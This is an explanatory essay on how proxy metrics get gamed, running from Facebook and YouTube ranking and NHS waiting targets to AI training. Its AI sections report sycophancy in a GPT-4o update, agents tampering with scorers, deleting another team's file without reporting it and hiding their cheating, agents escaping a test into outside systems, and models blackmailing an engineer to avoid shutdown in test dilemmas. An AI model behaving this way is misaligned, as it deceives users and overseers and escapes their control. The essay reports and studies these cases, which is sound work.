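That team proposed several remedies. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others wanted to stop the system from favouring posts that seemed likely to collect comments and shares as they passed from user to user. Early tests of this second change on political and health posts showed less false information, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020.

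When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was willing to run tests. But according to her memo of the meeting, Facebook would not launch the change, which was intended to make the feed less harmful, if it involved "a material tradeoff" with the points for meaningful interaction. Zuckerberg had introduced the ranking based on those points two years earlier to improve people's well-being. This is a fairly pure case of displacement, although the evidence is one employee's summary of one meeting. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share a political post. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

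Facebook's software could halve a post's ranking score when it classified the post as harmful, but this older safeguard had failed because some scores were too high for halving to matter. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that an average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with half that score would still appear at the top of anyone's feed.

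### The angry reaction

Merrill and Oremus also reported in the Washington Post that from 2017 Facebook counted an angry face as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response than tapping "like". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that their headline makes this look like a decision to promote anger, when "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" also counted as five likes. The objection is fair, since Facebook seems to have wanted strong reactions of any kind. It promoted anger because its formula did not distinguish between them.

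A staff member warned early on that this could favour controversial posts. Zuckerberg suggested in a public comment that users could click the angry face to show they disliked something, although doing so would bring them more such posts. In 2018 Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction to four likes. (Merrill and Oremus say it cut the value of all five reactions, Techdirt only anger.) By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, low-quality news and abusive political posts. Employees proposed lowering the value further, but managers were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another. Some staff pointed out that anger can be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government.

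Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, according to the company's data scientists, and they used the site as much as before.

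Facebook's counts may explain why it lost so little by the change. In a typical week in 2020, people clicked the angry face 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At the original values, anger would have earned about 2.1 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. Anger therefore supplied less than 2 percent of the total from these three, but it mattered because it was concentrated on the worst posts.

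Facebook made other changes at about the same time, so its change to the anger reaction may not explain all of the improvement. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments. People had been typing a single full stop under posts to push them up the feed, and each of these comments had been worth 15 likes.

### YouTube's clicks, minutes and stars

YouTube's engineers were trying to maximize clicks when Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011. Business Insider reports that views surged and that the team at first saw this as success. But a click shows only that someone opened a video. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow described videos whose preview picture showed a boxing knockout but which contained only a person talking about the fight. Other uploaders, whom viewers called "Reply Girls", copied the tags of popular videos so that their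 own would appear alongside them, and used preview pictures showing a low-cut top to attract clicks.

In 2012 YouTube switched to *watch time*, the number of minutes people spend viewing. Its system favoured videos that led to a longer visit overall, including whatever the viewer watched next. Views fell by 20 percent at once, and viewing time rose. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. Some uploaders immediately made their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups they had misunderstood, because it was counting the whole visit.

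Watch time made the knockout trick much less rewarding, since a viewer who leaves after four seconds contributes almost nothing. But *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said the new measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow later admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

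YouTube says it changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judges partly by surveys. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, which YouTube published in 2021, explains that the surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model predicts what everyone else would have said, and YouTube holds back some of the real answers to check the predictions.

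Suppose people watch a compulsive video for ten minutes on average and a good tutorial for five, but only 30 percent would give the compulsive video four stars or more, compared with 80 percent for the tutorial. The compulsive video has more watch time. But if viewing time doesn't depend on how people rate the video, the tutorial has more valued watchtime, with an average of four minutes compared with three.

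Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because someone can be delighted by a video that claims the Earth is flat. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw about a channel whose critics accuse it of promoting white supremacy. Its latest videos had over thirty times as many likes as dislikes, she said, because the people who watched it were fans. Viewers can also distort a score deliberately, as when many clicked "dislike" on YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against its policies. For news and similar subjects, YouTube therefore gives the judgements of trained human reviewers priority over satisfaction, and uses a model to extend those judgements to the rest of the site.

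YouTube reports that viewing time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos. It also says that demoting "borderline" videos, such as those claiming that the moon landing was faked, led to a 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. It doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. The 70 percent drop shows that YouTube can stop recommending something when it decides to, but not whether viewers are more satisfied than in 2012. YouTube's account gives no figure for satisfaction.

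YouTube still uses surveys. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube director Todd Beaupré said in 2025 that the company wants to know how viewers feel about the time they spend. PPC Land reports that he has also said the weights given to different signals vary between people and between devices. A like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easy to press, than on a television. Because the weights vary, marketers have no single list of points to turn into tips.

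Facebook swapped one set of recorded actions for another and called the new set meaningful, while YouTube also began asking viewers whether their time had been worthwhile. YouTube's approach seems better, because a viewer can watch to the end and still answer "no", whereas Facebook still gave a furious comment 30 points. But far less of YouTube's internal research has leaked than of Facebook's, which may be part of why YouTube looks better.

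### What people learn to post

A ranking changes what people make as well as what others see. Suppose a publisher has time for one article. A guide to houseplants would get 300 likes and 10 significant comments, and a list that insults its readers would get 100 likes and 200 significant comments. Ignoring the multipliers for closeness, the guide scores 600 points and the list 6,100. If the publisher writes the list, nobody can read the guide, including readers who sort their feed by date. Audits of X don't measure this effect because they compare only existing posts.

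Facebook's tests before the launch would probably also have missed how publishers and parties responded, because they changed what they wrote only once the new ranking applied to everybody. They had little reason to do so while most users kept the old ranking. The same problem affects most new proxies. In 2017 a long comment was probably a decent sign that two people cared about each other, because few people were writing posts to provoke them yet.

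People may also adjust without planning to. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares teach Twitter users to express more outrage. The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger dragged off a United Airlines plane. A program trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets identified moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish.

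When someone got twice as many likes and shares as usual for an outraged tweet, they expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. Brady and colleagues controlled for how much each person tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was small, and even smaller among people who had been on Twitter longer. This may be because people do most of their learning about what gets likes and shares early on, in which case the study understates the total effect. People whose contacts had more extreme politics also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics were.

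These results can't establish cause, since people who enjoy outrage may seek out others who do. So Brady and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 120 participants, on a simulated Twitter. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from their supposed new network. In one version nine of the twelve expressed outrage, and in the other none did. Participants then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as they could.

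In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes for everyone. Participants who had seen the outraged feed favoured an outraged tweet by about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes. Those who had seen the calm feed favoured neutral tweets at first, but they too moved towards outrage as they received likes. In the second experiment, participants who had seen the calm feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post more of them. People apparently learn to post whatever earns more likes, so a platform that rewarded calm posts might get more of them.

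The experiments are good evidence that feedback can change what people choose to post. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers told participants to seek likes and gave them ready-made tweets. The study also didn't test a ranking algorithm, which would affect likes by determining how many people see a post. And it measured what people expressed, not what they felt. In later work, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a tweet, and found that readers consistently thought the writers had been more outraged than they reported.

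### Time targets in court

Lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media have since produced more evidence about the targets. In February 2026 Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a case brought by a young woman against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She accused the companies of designing their apps to addict children. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026). Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) adds that Lanier presented later "milestones", which projected that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes a person in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

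Zuckerberg said the company used to have goals for time spent but had dropped them in favour of "utility and value". He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable, on the assumption that people do more of what is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg replied that this can be true but he didn't think it applied here.

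The emails show that Meta once had targets for time spent. The milestones are more ambiguous. A company can forecast a number without telling anyone to raise it, but a forecast that managers call a milestone easily becomes a target. The evidence is also selective, because lawyers on each side choose which documents a jury sees.

In August a second trial began in Oakland, in a case that 29 states had brought against Meta in 2023. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Béjar, a former Meta engineer, described a culture that put user numbers ahead of child safety. Meta settled the following week, before Zuckerberg could testify, so the jury never decided whether the states were right. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the deal covers 47 states and includes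 a "hard cap" on daily time. *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026) adds that, for teenagers, Meta will limit likes, the kind of feedback that Brady and colleagues studied.

According to Orlando Weekly, Meta will tighten the daily limits further, and pay the last 30 percent of the money, only if TikTok and YouTube agree to comparable measures, including a one-hour daily limit for young users. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". This condition is convenient for Meta, but he has a point, because if one app shuts after an hour and the others don't, a teenager can open another app.

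## What happens when AI systems are trained on ratings and tests

Companies that build chatbots collect ratings from some people and train a program to predict the ratings others would give, much as YouTube does with its star ratings. YouTube uses the predictions to choose among videos other people have made, while chatbot companies use them to change what their chatbots write.

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. The company trains it to imitate good answers, then shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. A *reward model* learns from many of these choices to give each answer a score. In the usual formula, if one answer scores g points more than another, the chance that a rater prefers it is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ). A one-point lead means a 73 percent chance, and a three-point lead means 95 percent. The chatbot then writes new answers,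 the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters never see most of the new answers the AI system produces during training. This makes the method affordable, but the scores those answers receive can drift unnoticed from the ratings people would give them.

### Pushing a reward model too far

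Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this drift. Asking people for new judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human raters. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then used only a smaller model's scores to improve a language model's answers, and treated the large model's score as the true quality of those answers.

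They tried to improve the answers with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*, which leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell.

A simple formula describes the curve. Let d be the distance between the original answers and the improved ones (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For best-of-n, the gain in the true score is

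d × (α − βd)

where α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first and β how quickly the errors catch up. The gain is greatest at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance it has disappeared. For reinforcement learning the formula is d × (α − β log d), which falls more slowly. There the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The distance d grows very slowly with n, so this sixtyfold increase in answers raises d by only about 30 percent and is a smaller extrapolation than the answer counts suggest.

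If the smaller model's errors had been independent of quality and followed a bell curve, the true score would have kept rising, as in the search among a thousand researchers. The team therefore suspects the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep raising its scores even when answers become far too long. In other experiments, the team had seen models write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

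Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Many developers penalise a model for moving too far from the original, but this penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early.

In these experiments, the "true" score was simply the score given by a larger reward model. The results therefore measure how a small reward model departs from a larger one, but not how the larger one departs from people's choices or how those choices depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted the raters' choices would have rewarded this behaviour.

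Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows the same rise and fall in these systems when the language model GPT-4 judges their answers, and the reinforcement learning formula fits the results well. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

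Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a limit that depends on the amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to produce up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever was smaller, where K is the divergence from the original model (d²) and M is the number of comparisons. Once K is larger than about log M, optimizing further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit slowly, since going from a thousand to a million doubles log M and so raises the limit by only about 41 percent.

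This gives developers a better idea of when to stop. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in Aouad and colleagues' results. But the judge was again a reward model, so there is much better evidence for the curves than for their connection to what people want.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI ran into the human side of the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous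 version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether it follows the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

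An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has a tenth of the weight, the frank answer wins 7.6 to 6.3. If approval has four tenths and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.4.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model. The results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it measured much of what the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore tend to do well in the trial.

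Some of the testers whose job was to talk to new models and judge their behaviour said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone. The company gave more weight to the model's good numbers than to the testers' vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

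OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release. It also promised to treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It planned to let some users volunteer for an earlier round of testing. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up for one pleasing answer doesn't show whether a month of such answers would be good for the user. People who rank feeds by engagement face the same problem.

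OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but the company was describing its own update, a week after the event, and gave no figures. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the flattery, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

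Experiments on users make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. In a 2025 study of eleven AI models, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The researchers then had about 1,600 participants discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a more neutral model. Those who got the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on such ratings will tend to get a more flattering model, even if every rater is sincere.

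Sycophancy remains a problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 complaints about AI agents, classifies 328 of them as sycophancy. The reports are unverified and come largely from sites that programmers use, so they are weak evidence of how common flattery is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, now includes one for sycophancy. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent on it in November 2026. Outsiders can therefore compare models on a fault for which OpenAI had no release test in April 2025.

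### Agents that cheat on tasks

Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Flattery doesn't help here because no person rates the result, but a model can still learn to pass the check without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Gray Swan measures how often AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, cheat in this way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that the company repeats each variant five times. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, or if it reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte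 file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The table lists some of the rates published by early December 2026. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tests.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
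| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

On the same tasks, one model cheated in about one run in 125 and another in five runs out of eight. The model that cheated least is also one of the most capable, so training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Rates also vary among models from the same developer, with Google's three ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. But Gray Swan tests finished models, which differ in their data, size and training, so we can't tell from its figures which of these caused the variation.

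A low rate on these tasks may also not carry over to other settings. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA reports that in the same month a group of OpenAI agents, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

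AI agents can cheat much more often when they work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent did so if they saw that the cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On new problems, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

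These rates partly reflect the instructions. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, with no example to copy, when Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. An agent could take that as permission to cheat. The comparisons between agents that had and hadn't seen an example of cheating are stronger evidence, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

### Training for the test

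A developer whose model fails a safety test can train it on similar cases until it passes. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible, using emails about his affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training, mainly on the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

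The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these had surprisingly little effect. They then produced better responses by telling the model to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, and removed that instruction before training. The model refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed its reasons more in the second.

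The most efficient training data was quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's published principles. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
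| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour with fuller reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the test, but not elsewhere. The one trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in an automated audit, which covers a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on test-like cases lowered the measured rate without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. They warn that such training can make things worse in one respect, because the developer loses a test that could have revealed the problem.

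After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods.

The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which two models were taught different statements of values and then given identical examples of good behaviour. The models could draw different values from the same examples, depending on which statement they had learned.

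The advice conversations were examples too, so these results don't show that a model needs reasons instead of examples. They were unusually good examples, because Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. So changing the subject does little by itself, and the quality of the answers matters a great deal. The researchers had also tried using Anthropic's reward model to choose the training transcripts, but this worked even less well than keeping those in which the model behaved well. They think the reward model was itself unreliable in such situations.

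Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has since been more pessimistic. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people want, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

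Kutasov and colleagues' results and Lindsey's statement can both be right. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over much further than other training, but not that it carries over everywhere, and their best results come from older models. Lindsey summarizes experience and gives no rate to compare with theirs. Lindsey also says that checking is getting harder. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may not show a developer why a model behaved well.

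But training against tests sometimes works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would improve a model's scores on public safety tests for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

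The set-up may explain much of this success. Anthropic, which announced the results in August 2026, says each fault typically had three to five tests, and the agents could not use a method that damaged the model's general abilities. A method that merely taught the model the peculiarities of one test would have done little to raise its scores on the others. Researchers also already knew how to measure these faults, whereas OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 included no test for flattery.

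### Detailed rules or five values

Developers also have to decide what they are training a model to do. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed advice on style. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a model should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what they want. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

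According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, and the new one puts more emphasis on judging the situation.

A detailed rule is an easy goal to measure. Suppose a company tells its chatbot never to begin an answer by praising the question. Anyone can count the violations, compare two versions of the chatbot and prove that the company has broken its word. But the chatbot can follow the rule and still call a user's reckless business plan brilliant in its second paragraph. The company could add a rule about business plans, but it would then need others for poems, diets and quarrels.

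A value such as care covers all these cases, including ones that nobody foresaw. But people will disagree about whether the chatbot has met it. One reviewer may call an encouraging answer kind, while another calls it flattery. Such disagreement makes it harder for outsiders to show that a company has failed, and easier for the company to defend whatever its model does. OpenAI has kept some firm boundaries, which suggests that it doesn't want to leave the most serious matters to judgment.

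A company that writes down a value still has to rely on proxies for it. Training a model to be caring requires deciding which answers show care, and with millions of answers, a reward model or another AI will often make that decision. The model being trained may then learn to give answers that this rater counts as caring, even when they aren't. Explaining the reasons behind the value, as in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, may reduce this risk, but nobody has yet published evidence on whether OpenAI's new Spec makes its models behave better.

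The GPT-4o update shows how both approaches can fail. OpenAI's Model Spec at the time explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for whether the model followed that instruction. When a few testers sensed that something was wrong, OpenAI trusted the numbers it had over the testers' concerns.

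## When clear targets work and how to limit the harm

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI relied too heavily on its measures, but it also had no measure of flattery. When measures fail, it can therefore make sense to add others, replace them or give them less weight. English hospitals in the 2000s provide some of the best evidence on this choice. The government set them very clear targets and punished managers who missed them, while Scotland ran a similar health service without this system of targets and penalties.

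### Hospital waiting times in England

In 2000 the government announced that after March 2001 nobody in England should wait more than 18 months for non-emergency hospital treatment. It then lowered the limit in steps, to six months by the end of 2005. Officials checked progress every month. From 2001 they also published a star rating for each organization in the National Health Service (NHS), which combined a few key targets with a wider set of indicators, about 50 in all. Under this regime, which critics called "targets and terror", managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs, and those who did well got more freedom.

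The reported results were impressive. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments in 2002, but only 5.3 percent did in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, hardly any patients on waiting lists in England had waited more than a year for non-emergency admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

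Ambulance services also improved. From 1996, their target was to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After the target became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, point out that the other UK countries had the same target, but only England built it into a ranking. The target apparently did little until the government attached publicity and penalties to it.

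But some of the figures were false. An official study found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. These services recorded an implausible number of arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just after. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. Others cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring them. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time.

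The worst harm Bevan and Hood report happened at an eye clinic. The hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result.

In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target. Nobody had audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real.

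Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, came closer to an answer by comparing England with Scotland before and after the targets. They used records of individual admissions rather than the waiting-list returns the government used to judge hospitals. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how many days longer English patients waited than Scottish ones. The 90th percentile is the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded.

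| Wait | Gap before the targets (days) | Gap afterwards (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |
| 75th percentile | 35 | 24 |
| 90th percentile | 105 | 50 |
| Average | 26 | 14 |

The gap roughly halved, both on average and for patients with very long waits, while the shortest waits rose by about a day relative to Scotland. Part of the change came from Scotland, where long waits became more common. Propper and colleagues think long waits would otherwise have become more common in England too, because they did in Wales and Northern Ireland.

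They also looked for the harms that the multitask model predicts. English hospitals could have shortened their waiting lists by accepting fewer people, but compared with Scotland they added 8 percent more patients to the lists and admitted 11 percent more. The team found no effect on emergency admissions or length of stay, and did not find that hospitals had delayed urgent cases to treat people who were about to breach the limit. It saw no sign in death rates that care had got worse, and on some measures care improved. The team found that hospitals had manipulated their lists by suspending some patients and removing others, but it concluded from the death rates that this had not harmed anyone's health.

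The targets were not the only change in England. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* associates the shorter waits of the 2000s with several activities, including an increase in the supply of care. The results of Propper and colleagues hold when they adjust for health spending, staffing and need, but a comparison of only two countries cannot rule out every other difference. Their related paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found that the comparison depended somewhat on whether the data were published or unpublished, though England improved relative to Scotland with both.

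These findings are consistent with what happened at the eye clinic, because Propper and colleagues studied waits for admission, not for outpatient appointments, and judged the quality of care mainly by deaths. A patient who went blind would not appear in their figures. The targets seem to have helped most patients and badly hurt a few whom nobody was counting. Bevan, who had documented so much of the gaming, still thought the targets worthwhile. In the *BMJ* debate *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), he answered no and argued that they had brought real improvements in care. Davies writes in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog* that there is good evidence that the four-hour target substantially reduced deaths.

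But setting a target does not add beds or surgeons. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven official waiting-time targets. It recommends setting only a few targets, based on how much care the service can provide.

### Where targets should do well

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what the staff do and whether they can observe the results. David Manheim quotes these two questions in his Ribbonfarm essay on overpowered metrics. The table gives examples from Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* (1989).

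| | Managers can see the results | Managers cannot see the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | A tax office | An army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot see the work** | An army at war | A school |

Targets suit a tax office, since its managers can count the forms that clerks process and check a sample for mistakes. In wartime a general can't watch every platoon but soon learns whether they hold the hill, so it makes sense to set the objective and let the platoons choose the method. A peacetime army can drill and inspect its soldiers but can't show that it would win a war, so it may come to value neat drill for its own sake. A head teacher sees few lessons and may never learn how they affected the pupils, so a target is especially likely to replace the school's purpose.

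Most organizations fit more than one of these categories. A hospital can easily measure waiting times, but establishing whether an operation was worth having is much harder.

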